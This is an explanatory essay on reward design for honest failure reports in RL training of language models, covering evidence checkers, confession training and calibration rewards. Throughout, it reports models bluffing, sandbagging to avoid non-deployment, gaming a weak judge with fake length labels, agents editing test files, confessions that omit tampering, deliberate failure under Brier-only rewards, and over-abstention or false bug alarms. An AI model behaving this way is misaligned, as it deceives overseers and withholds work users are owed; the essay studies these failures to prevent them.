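Requiring evidence makes the reward for a report uncertain, because the check may reject a truthful report. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) calculates when a model will still learn to report. In the paper's main example, a model must judge whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can check by running the function on that input. Or it can answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can prove.

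In one of their examples, the function should compute the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression as $a + (n-1)d$, but the planted fault changes this to $a + (n-2)d$. With $a = 1$, $n = 5$ and $d = 2$, the function returns 7 instead of 9, so these inputs are a valid counterexample.

Suppose that "correct" always earns $b$, that a confirmed counterexample earns $r$ and a rejected one 0, and that the checker accepts the model's counterexamples with probability $p$. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that earns $b$ for certain, and the honest answer earns $pr$ on average. If $k$ of the $n$ attempts in a GRPO group bluff, the average advantages without group normalization are

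$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b) .$$

Training therefore favors the honest answer when $pr/b > 1$. This is Chow's rule with the roles reversed, because the safe choice here is the dishonest one.

An agent on a blocked task has a similar choice between "done" and "blocked, with evidence". Let $b$ be the average reward for a false success claim. If the grader accepts 30% of false claims and gives no penalty for rejected ones, $b$ is 0.3. If the check accepts 60% of the agent's truthful reports, the reward for an accepted report must be above 0.5 to make reporting the block the better choice. If the agent learns to quote the sign-in page and the acceptance rate rises to 90%, a reward above 0.33 is enough.

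The check also limits the expected reward for a lazy report. On the solvable version, that reward is only $r$ times the rate at which the check wrongly accepts the report, or 0.05 at a 5% rate and $r = 1$. This means $r$ can be much higher without giving the agent a reason to stop early.

### Three tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on small models that gave single answers and used no tools. They measured $p$ before reinforcement learning by sampling the model's evidence and counting how much of it the checker accepted.

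Most of the runs used Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and rules. The model has to decide whether a goal follows from the facts. It proves "derivable" with a chain of rules and "underivable" with a complete list of what does follow. Each underivable problem is a copy of a derivable one with one element of a rule replaced, so the two have the same length and number of rules. An answer of "derivable" without a valid proof received a reward of 0.6, to imitate a claim that nobody can check.

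The code test used altered reference solutions to short programming problems and rewarded "correct" with 0.3. In the abstention test, on grade-school mathematics, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward puts this in the same form, with $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$. Here "I don't know" is the unchecked claim, so a collapse means that the model gives that response even to questions it could answer correctly.

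A run survived if the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test problems at the end, and collapsed if it did so on at most 20%. For abstention, the honest verdict is an attempted answer. The table gives the value of $pr/b$ closest to the threshold among those at which all runs collapsed, and the closest among those at which all runs survived. "Sharpened" models had first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists.

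| Test | Starting $p$ | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

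No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is impressive for a rule with no fitted constants. But most entries rest on one or two runs, and the range for code is wide. At a ratio of 1.25, a developer who stopped the Qwen coder's run at step 40 would have kept a model that never flagged a buggy program, and by step 100 it had recovered to flagging only 39% of them.

In the abstention test, the rule gives a threshold penalty of 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model in both runs ended up abstaining on at least 99% of the problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94% of the problems. At this lower penalty, answering raised the expected reward only if the model was right more than 75% of the time, and training raised its accuracy from 70% to above that level within 40 steps.

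None of these runs used group normalization. For the first Datalog model, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that normalization would lower the threshold to about $r = b$, or a ratio of 0.77. When every piece of evidence in a group is valid, the spread between $r$ and $b$ is small, and dividing by it magnifies the advantage of the honest answers. They didn't test this calculation in training, so developers who use standard GRPO can't assume that the threshold is 1.

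### Checked pay and random pay

When a model survives below the threshold, it is probably because it got better at producing evidence during training. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery in some Datalog runs. The lottery rewarded the honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the evidence was valid. Both rewards had the same average at the start, but only the checker gave a higher reward for better evidence.

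In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five checked runs survived and two ended in between. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in the four checked runs first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The share of valid evidence in their training samples ended 12 percentage points above the starting model's. About 1 point of that gain came from the model choosing easier problems, and the other 11 came from improvement.

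Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Below the threshold, training makes honest attempts rarer, but each checked attempt also teaches the model to produce better evidence. If $p$ rises enough while attempts are still common, honesty recovers. They fitted a simple model of the race and recorded its forecast before running three more pairs on the harder Datalog problems. The forecast was that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving within 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. All the lottery runs did collapse, and none of the checked runs survived, though the checked runs still ended with 20% to 47% honest verdicts, compared with almost none under the lottery.

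A careless judge would work much like the lottery. If it accepted 77% of truthful reports regardless of their content, an agent would have no incentive to quote the error message or test whether a refresh helps.

### The early dip and the danger of overpaying

Even above the threshold, honesty often falls before it rises. Training on correct programs teaches the model to answer "correct", and much of that lesson carries over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov derive that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

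$$W_t\,(\tilde p\, r - b) > s\,W_o\, c .$$

Here $h$ is the probability that the model calls a given program buggy, $W_t$ is the sum of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy programs, and $W_o$ is the same sum over the correct ones. Both sums shrink as $h$ approaches 0 or 1. The model's success rate, weighted toward buggy programs with $h$ near 1/2, is $\tilde p$, and $c$ is the reward it loses by calling a correct program buggy. The factor $s$ measures how strongly an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on buggy programs. It was close to 1 in all the models measured, so their verdicts on both kinds of program moved almost together. This resembles the shared signal in the collapse theory of Che and colleagues.

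The left side is the push toward honesty from the buggy programs, and the right side is the opposing push from the correct ones. So $\tilde p r/b$ has to exceed 1 by a margin $\kappa$, equal to the right side divided by $W_t b$. At the start of the code training, the threshold was a $pr/b$ of about 2.1, and in runs below it, bluffing increased at first. Once the model reliably recognizes correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks, $\kappa$ falls and the threshold returns to 1.

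The same coupling limits how large the reward for a report should be, because rewarding the model for calling buggy programs "buggy" also makes it more likely to call correct programs "buggy". The table shows the percentage of each kind of program that the models judged correctly at the end of training.

| Ratio $pr/b$ | Qwen coder: buggy / correct programs | Phi: buggy / correct programs |
|---|---|---|
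| Before training | 66 / 80 | 65 / 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 / 100 | 3 / 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 / 97 | 49 / 94 |
| 2 | 74 / 79 | 66 / 78 |
| 3 | 93 / 45 | 87 / 52 |
| 1.25, trained on buggy programs only | 100 / 0 | – |

At a ratio of 3, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. They earned nothing for these false alarms, because no counterexample to a correct program can pass the check, whereas saying "correct" would have earned them 0.3. So checking the evidence doesn't by itself prevent false reports.

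A simple calculation gives nearly the same limit. Half the training programs were buggy, so a model that couldn't tell buggy programs from correct ones would get an average reward of $pr/2$ by always answering "buggy" and $b$ by always answering "correct". Always answering "buggy" therefore gives more reward when $pr/b$ exceeds 2. Bottman and Oblomkov's measured couplings put the limit at 2.15 to 2.2. A smaller share of buggy programs would raise the limit, to about 3.3 at 30%, but would also make the early dip deeper.

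The limit may be higher for an agent, because a false report of failure on a solvable task forfeits the full reward for finishing it. The Datalog problems had this structure, since a valid proof earned 1 and an unproved claim earned 0.6. The estimated limit for those problems was about 4, and the model still got 98% of the derivable ones right at a ratio of 3.

The run on buggy programs alone shows most clearly why faulty tasks should be paired with solvable ones. It had no early dip, and after ten steps the model recognized 92% of buggy programs, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a related finding by Zhan and colleagues that models invented bugs in correct code after being trained to debug with rewards only for passing unit tests.

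### Paying generously, then cutting

Training raises $p$ and shrinks $\kappa$, so a trained model can stay honest at a payment that would have made the untrained model bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a generous payment for checked reports and cutting it once the model's current success rate satisfies $pr/b > 1$ at the lower payment.

On the easier Datalog problems, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the payment to a level equivalent to a ratio of 0.95 for the original model. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. On the harder problems, they sharpened the model for 200 steps, then trained it in three separate runs at a payment equivalent to a ratio of 0.92 for the original model. Honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. Without the sharpening phase, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended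 between 20% and 47%.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the schedule, because the models that went through a phase with a high reward for failure reports trained for longer overall. Each result also depends on a single model trained with that high reward. A developer who can keep the high reward also needs a reason to lower it. One might be that it has begun to cause false reports on solvable tasks, as in the code runs at a ratio of 3.

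Collapse doesn't seem to erase the model's internal information about which problems are derivable. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell derivable problems from underivable ones. The collapsed models trained on the easier problems labeled nearly every problem derivable, but the probe still scored a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

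### Paying for the right reason

A report can correctly say that the task is blocked but give the wrong reason. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a benchmark of agents whose tools fail, has a separate label for this, "unfaithful refusal". Annotators see what the tool can do, so they can check the agent's reason.

Liang and colleagues built this distinction into the reward for Abstain-R1, their 3B model. One of their examples gives the equation $\cos(\arctan x) = x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. A useful reply declines to answer and says $y$ is missing. The table shows the rewards, excluding a separate point for correct formatting.

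| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right missing information | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong reason or none | −1 | 0.3 |

About 30% of the training questions had no answer. The questions came from a dataset of 50,000 paired instances, so the developer knew which ones called for an abstention and could penalize false abstentions without penalizing failed attempts. A second small model compared the stated reason for abstaining with a reference.

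These rewards discourage abstaining on everything, which would earn at most $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ per question. They also favor giving a specific reason for abstaining. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a question that has an answer. If it can name the missing information, abstaining has the higher expected reward once the chance that the question has no answer exceeds 60%, compared with 83% if it can only say "I don't know".

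Liang and colleagues report that Abstain-R1 handles unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and remains strong on answerable ones. They also found that the model learned most of its skill at naming missing information from supervised examples, so the result is weaker evidence for the reward than the design might suggest. The model also gives single answers without tools, so it only has to find a gap in the text of a question, while an agent may have to click through several pages to find out what is missing.

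WebArena-Verified, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, uses a fixed list of failure reasons, so it doesn't need a judge. Its predecessor accepted "N/A" for impossible tasks, so an agent could get credit after hardly looking. According to ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks*, the agent must now choose a specific status, such as "not found", "permission denied" or "action not allowed", and the scorer requires an exact match. With $M$ possible statuses, a blind guess is right about one time in $M$.

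That is a good defense against a lazy "N/A", but it would be weaker in training, where the agent could learn which status is most common and choose it whenever a task looks difficult. Exact matching can also reject a truthful report, since an expired session might count as either "permission denied" or "action not allowed", and every such rejection lowers $p$. The scorer ignores the explanation, so an agent that picks the right status and invents the details gets full credit.

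### Reporting that the grader can be cheated

The blocker can also be in the grading. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports agents that edited the test files and a grader that applied the reference solution itself in 2.5% of cases. An agent trained on rewards from such tasks learns either to cheat or nothing at all.

*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a forum post, proposes rewarding an agent for reporting flaws that let it cheat on a task. The agent could file the report through a tool, and an accepted report would earn slightly more than passing the task, for instance 110% of the reward. The agent would have to explain the flaw and submit two nearly identical solutions that should both obviously fail, one of which passes because of the flaw. Several language models would judge the report, and a human would confirm it and have the task repaired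 or withdrawn.

The post also proposes planting known flaws in some tasks and severely penalizing an agent that exploits one silently. Other tasks would have graders that the developer believes are secure, and an agent that reported one of them as flawed would lose points or the right to report. After a rejected report, the agent would normally get the task again without the option to report.

Nobody has tested the proposal. Its author warns that it is much more complex than the existing remedy of telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. The proposal could also make models better at cheating, because it trains them to look for flaws, and a model might learn to persuade the judges to accept false reports. A commenter asked how a developer could punish a cheat discovered long after the training step that rewarded it. The author would prefer to return to an earlier saved version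 of the model, correct the score and continue training from there.

The suggested bonus is also small. If silent cheating always earns 1 and an accepted report earns 1.1, reporting earns more only if the judges accept more than 91% of truthful reports. The planted flaws and their penalties would reduce the reward for cheating and so lower that threshold. A larger bonus would also lower it, but would give agents more reason to search for flaws instead of working on the task. The code experiments suggest that a larger bonus might also lead agents to report sound graders.

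### Failures without an answer key

Planted faults don't provide an answer key for tasks that are merely too hard for the model. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, a model that can't solve an answerable question loses a point for admitting it and nothing for a wrong guess. Training on pairs with this penalty may therefore teach an agent to recognize missing tools but make it less willing to admit that it lacks the skill. The tasks on which OpenAI rewarded admissions of failure included coding tasks too large for the model. Labels that mark a task as too hard go out of date as the model improves.

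A model may correctly suspect that a program is buggy but be unable to find an input that breaks it. If its chance of finding one is below $b/r$, it earns more by calling the program correct. In five of the Datalog runs that survived, between 14% and 21% of the underivable training problems were in this position. Yet Bottman and Oblomkov found that honesty on these problems fell and recovered along with honesty on the others. Rewarding reports with evidence may therefore also encourage truthful reports without it. But this probably happens because the model shifts its verdicts on different problems together, which also produced the false alarms on correct programs.

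An agent often can't tell whether it is blocked or lacks the skill to continue. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools and, after a failure, gave them a brief hint about what was wrong with the tools. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84% accuracy with the hint, compared with 52% when it got more computation instead. Most of the failures that looked like broken tools were therefore recoverable, but the agent had not worked out what was wrong. Reporting that "the tool doesn't work" would have been accurate in those cases, but it would not have justified giving up, because the agent could have succeeded with the right diagnosis.

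Other blockers disappear before anyone can check them. A site may be down for two minutes, or a colleague may lock a file and then release it. If the checker repeats the agent's steps an hour later, everything works and a truthful report looks false. The developer can save every tool response and check the report against that record. The record can confirm that the agent saw an error, but not that a retry would have failed. The record is even less help when a tool returns a plausible wrong value without an error message. Agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* treated such a result as a problem in 58.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% when the tool reported an error. In training, the developer knows the value is wrong because they planted it, but in ordinary use the record would look the same as that of a working tool.

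## Scoring honesty separately from task success

When an agent reports that a task was too hard for it, the developer usually has no answer key to check the report against. Deciding how much reward the report should get is also difficult, because a single reward has to cover both doing the work and telling the truth about it. The developer can instead keep the task reward unchanged and add a second score for whether the model describes its work truthfully. An agent that fails and says so then gets 0 for the task and full credit for honesty.

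A separate honesty score doesn't have to encourage giving up. Suppose a truthful report earns $h$ after success or failure, task success earns 1 and has probability $p$, and an attempt carries an effort penalty $c$. The expected reward is $p + h - c$ for trying and $h$ for giving up, so trying is better whenever $p > c$, whatever the size of $h$. With an effort penalty of 0.05, the agent should attempt any task with more than a 5% chance of success. If a single score instead gave 0.9 for a failure report, that threshold would rise to 50%. But the separate score doesn't reduce over-persistence when effort carries no penalty.

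### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession", a second output separate from the answer to the user. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
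2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer, asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have satisfied, analyzes whether it satisfied each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
4. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the uncertainties covered.
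5. That score trains only the confession and never changes the reward for the answer.

If admissions lowered the task reward, a model that had cheated to pass a coding test would lose reward by saying so. With separate scores, it keeps the reward for passing the test and earns another for admitting that it cheated. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they took.

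A developer who scores honesty separately would also need to calculate a separate advantage for the confession's tokens. Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so adding the honesty score to the total reward would also reinforce whatever the agent did before an easy confession.

Because the system message requires a report, the model doesn't have to produce one by chance before training can reward it. This avoids the situation Feng and colleagues studied, in which training didn't reward disclosure and disclosure drifted widely.

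The judge can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it instead of confessing. Barak and colleagues explain why they expect the model to confess anyway. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more on the task. If the judge would believe a denial 50% of the time, confessing still earns more as long as the judge accepts more than 50% of honest confessions. An honest confession should be easy to accept, since the model can point to the line that cheats, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for every possible fault. Bottman and Oblomkov made the same comparison for counterexamples and proofs, except that here an accepted denial and an accepted admission earn the same amount, so only the acceptance rates matter.

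The judge therefore doesn't need a label for whether the model broke an instruction. Barak and colleagues see this as a major advantage because developers can train confessions on any ordinary task, not only on tasks with planted faults.

### What the model confessed

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over the tests. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

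A more informative experiment used a weak judge to score both the answer and the confession. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. This supports the idea that admitting a failure can be easier than hiding it, at least when the judge can verify the fault once someone points it out.

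Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but after misbehavior, confessions became more likely to name the broken instruction instead of expressing uncertainty. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in a setting where the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the confession included the wrong answers but not the intent to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. They would be serious in a failure report, because admitting wrong answers without giving the reason resembles naming the wrong blocker.

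Most of the other missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. So confession training helps mainly with failures the model knows about. If an agent assumes an expense went through because it clicked Submit, it won't report that the submission failed, even if it is honest.

The judge could also reward a confession that leaves out the worst part. Suppose an agent has tampered with a measurement in a way that the judge would detect 2% of the time. If the agent explains the tampering, the judge wrongly marks the explanation as inaccurate 10% of the time. Omitting the tampering then succeeds 98% of the time and admitting it succeeds 90% of the time, so training favors a confession that lists some minor faults and leaves out the tampering. The argument that honesty is easier holds for a crude trick with a visible line of code,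 but it is much weaker for subtle misconduct, where an honest account is hard to follow and an omission is hard to detect. Planted faults would help because the developer knows what the confession should contain.

Barak and colleagues tested whether a model's confessions help a second model monitor it. The usual monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In many of the tests, a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved detection. Several of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not quite misconduct, so the comparison may be unfair to confessions. Confessions also work when the model writes no chain of thought. But because their format is fixed, a model may answer every question honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

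All these results come from OpenAI, which describes the experiments as a proof of concept with relatively little computation and data.

### Scoring a stated probability

A judge has to interpret a confession, but a program can score a stated probability by comparing it with the result. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

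$$(q-y)^2 .$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 60%, its score is 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.24. If its stated confidence is 90%, the scores are 0.01 and 0.81, and the average rises to 0.33. Any stated confidence other than 60% gives a worse average, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

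Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine this score with the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

$$R = y - (q-y)^2 .$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states probability $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The model maximizes this by stating $q = p$, which leaves $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be right.

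The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to guess. Another version trained on mathematics. In every task, the model gave a single answer without using tools.

The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a second 7B model trained to estimate whether the first model's answers were right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Separation is the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

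| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets: correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets: with second model | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Six other datasets: RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
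| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics: with second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss in correct answers. But a well-calibrated model can still be poor at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model that got 62% of HotpotQA answers right and gave every answer 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.24. The RLCR-trained model's score was only slightly better, at 0.21. It had learned how often it was right overall, but much less about which answers were right, so a confidence threshold would remove many correct answers along with the wrong ones. On unfamiliar datasets, its stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several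 contradictory answers.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Giving RLCR's prompt to reason about uncertainty to the model trained only on correctness reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Making the RLCR model skip that reasoning raised its error only to 0.09. The reasoning may still contain useful information. According to MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a summary for general readers, classifiers judged answers better when they could also read the model's reasoning about its uncertainty, especially if the classifiers were small.

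### One confidence for every threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Jiayun Wu and colleagues first trained a model with a random confidence target $t$ stated in each prompt. The model hardly adjusted to the target, and it refused too often even when the target was 0 and errors carried no penalty.

They then asked the model to answer every question and state its confidence $q$, and they applied the targets afterward. At a given target, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one $2t-1$, and the program withholds the answer if $q < t$. Averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives

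$$\int_0^q (2y-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt \;=\; 2qy - q^2 \;=\; y - (q-y)^2 ,$$

which is exactly the RLCR reward. So a model trained with the Brier score is in effect preparing for every error penalty at once, and a user can choose the threshold later without retraining it.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4B version of Qwen3 on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The model solved 39.5% of them with their method, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training. They then withheld each answer with a stated confidence below 50% and counted a decision as right if it delivered a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. The model made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary training and 72% for GPT-5, which solved 68% of the problems.

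They describe the result as a skill that transfers to other subjects, but their test on SimpleQA's factual questions is less encouraging. Calibration error improved from 0.82 to 0.46, but the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. Withholding every answer would therefore have been the right decision 94% of the time, while relying on the model's confidence led to the right decision 54% of the time. An agent trained on coding tasks might be similarly overconfident about filling in forms.

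Wu and colleagues also tried measuring confidence without asking the model to state it. At the end of an answer, PPO's critic, which predicts the reward, estimates the chance of success. This estimate had a calibration error of 0.06 on BeyondAIME, lower than that of the stated confidence, but 0.67 on SimpleQA.

### When a deliberately wrong answer earns more

If the reward contains only the Brier score, a model can earn a perfect score with useless answers. Suppose it has a 30% chance of answering a hard question correctly. An honest attempt with a stated confidence of 30% has an average Brier score of 0.21. If the model instead writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, its score is 0, the best possible.

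*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* analyzes this with a reward that gives correctness a weight of $\alpha$:

$$\alpha y + 1 - (q-y)^2 .$$

Raising the chance of a correct answer by a small amount changes the average reward by $\alpha - 1 + 2q$ times that amount. With $\alpha = 0$ and an honest confidence $q$ below 0.5, the average reward falls, so training makes the model worse at questions it usually gets wrong and rewards it for reporting the decline accurately. With $\alpha$ above 1, the average reward rises at every confidence, so the model always has an incentive to improve. With $\alpha$ exactly 1, a model that states a confidence of 0 gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so it has no incentive to improve.

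Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, observed the problem in training. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several reward functions to answer questions and state its confidence. The table shows its accuracy in percent. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, and its penalty for confident mistakes has no limit.

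| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier score, equal weight | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier score, double weight on Brier | 31.9 | 0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 27.5 | 0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |

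With the Brier score alone, accuracy also fell to zero on easy BigMath problems, 95% of which the model could solve when trained for correctness. A nonsense answer given with zero confidence gets a perfect score of 0 on every question, while an answer with a 90% chance of being right, given with 90% confidence, averages 0.09. The formula for small changes wouldn't predict this drop in accuracy, since it favors improvement on questions with a chance of success above 50%.

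Doubling the weight of the Brier score gives deliberate failure a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. On the modified HotpotQA questions, the double weight cut accuracy by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, so the model seemed to choose where to give up. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, the single-answer equivalent of a lazy report. This earned the honesty reward because the model had no chance of being right once it had decided not to try. However, the same double weight hardly changed accuracy on BigMath, so the incentive doesn't always take effect.

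Tan and colleagues prove which rewards avoid this problem. As the stated confidence $q$ rises, the reward for a right answer must rise and the reward for a wrong answer must fall, in the ratio $1-q$ to $q$. The agent then earns the most, on average, by stating the true probability. At a confidence of 0, a right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one. If correctness and the Brier score have equal weight, both answers earn 0, so the reward meets this second condition. If the Brier score has double weight, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, so the reward doesn't meet it.

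By this standard, a correctness weight of 1 is enough, and both RLCR and Tan and colleagues' equal-weight runs kept nearly all their accuracy. Requiring a weight above 1 is therefore best understood as a precaution, because it gives a model whose confidence has fallen to zero an incentive to improve, which equal weights do not.

The choice of reward also affects whether the remaining errors lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested penalizes overconfidence more heavily, which would suit an agent whose false success claims are especially harmful. This reward reduced overconfidence, but on DeepMath it lowered accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%.

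### Answering always and withholding later

Che and colleagues proposed their combined reward to fix the collapse they had found, in which training on hard questions made a model stop answering easy ones. With this reward, the model must answer every question during training and report its confidence in each answer. The developer withholds answers below a confidence threshold only once the model is in use.

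This removes the shrinking factor that causes the collapse, because every answer comes with a confidence report. The pull toward the true probability grows in proportion to the report's error. In simulations, a dead zone returned when Che and colleagues stopped scoring differences in confidence below the threshold for answering. So training has to score the whole range of confidence, including values too low for the answer to be delivered.

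They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a correctness weight of 2 on the same mix of easy and hard questions that had caused the collapse. In three runs, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. The large difference from the collapsed models supports the explanation that the option to abstain during training caused the collapse.

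However, a linear probe read the models' confidence in these runs from their internal state after the question, and the models did not state it in words. The runs therefore tested the reward but not whether it can teach a model to say "I'm 70% sure", although the RLCR experiments suggest that it can.

### Agents whose attempts have consequences

A model can safely answer every question on a quiz because somebody can withhold a bad answer. An agent may already have changed something by the time it states its confidence. If it cancels a flight and then reports a 50% chance of finding a window seat on the next one, the estimate may be perfectly calibrated, but the user has lost the flight. On the expense form with the expired session, an agent that must always attempt the task may have no way to continue except guessing the password.

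During training, the developer can use a simulated airline where cancellations cost nothing. Once deployed, the agent would have to state its confidence before any step it can't undo, and proceed only if that confidence was above a threshold. Suppose the reward is 1 for rebooking into a window seat, 0.3 for a report before canceling and −0.5 for a report after canceling. Under the attempt threshold formula, the agent should cancel only if its chance of success is above 53%. The company could raise the threshold for expensive tickets without retraining the agent.

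An early estimate has less information to go on. Che and colleagues' probe used only the question, before the model had answered, and they name the probe as the limiting factor for the 1.5B model. Wu and colleagues noticed a related weakness when they tracked the critic's estimate through mathematical solutions. The estimate fell when the model discovered a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that contained the mistake. The equivalent for an agent would be confidence that stays high through the cancellation and drops when the search for seats finds none.

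Scoring confidence does have an advantage over all-or-nothing grading, because it rewards agents for checking their work. In the earlier example, an expense is 60% likely to be in the system, and the reward deducts 0.05 for the effort of opening the list of expenses. All-or-nothing grading gives an average of 0.60 for claiming success at once and 0.55 for opening the list first. Under the RLCR reward, an agent that honestly states 60% without checking earns $0.6^2 = 0.36$ on average. If it opens the list, it can state 100% or 0% and lose nothing on the Brier score, so it averages 0.55. In general, a check that shows for certain whether the claim is true raises the average reward by $p(1-p)$, before the deduction for effort. This gain is largest when the agent is most uncertain.

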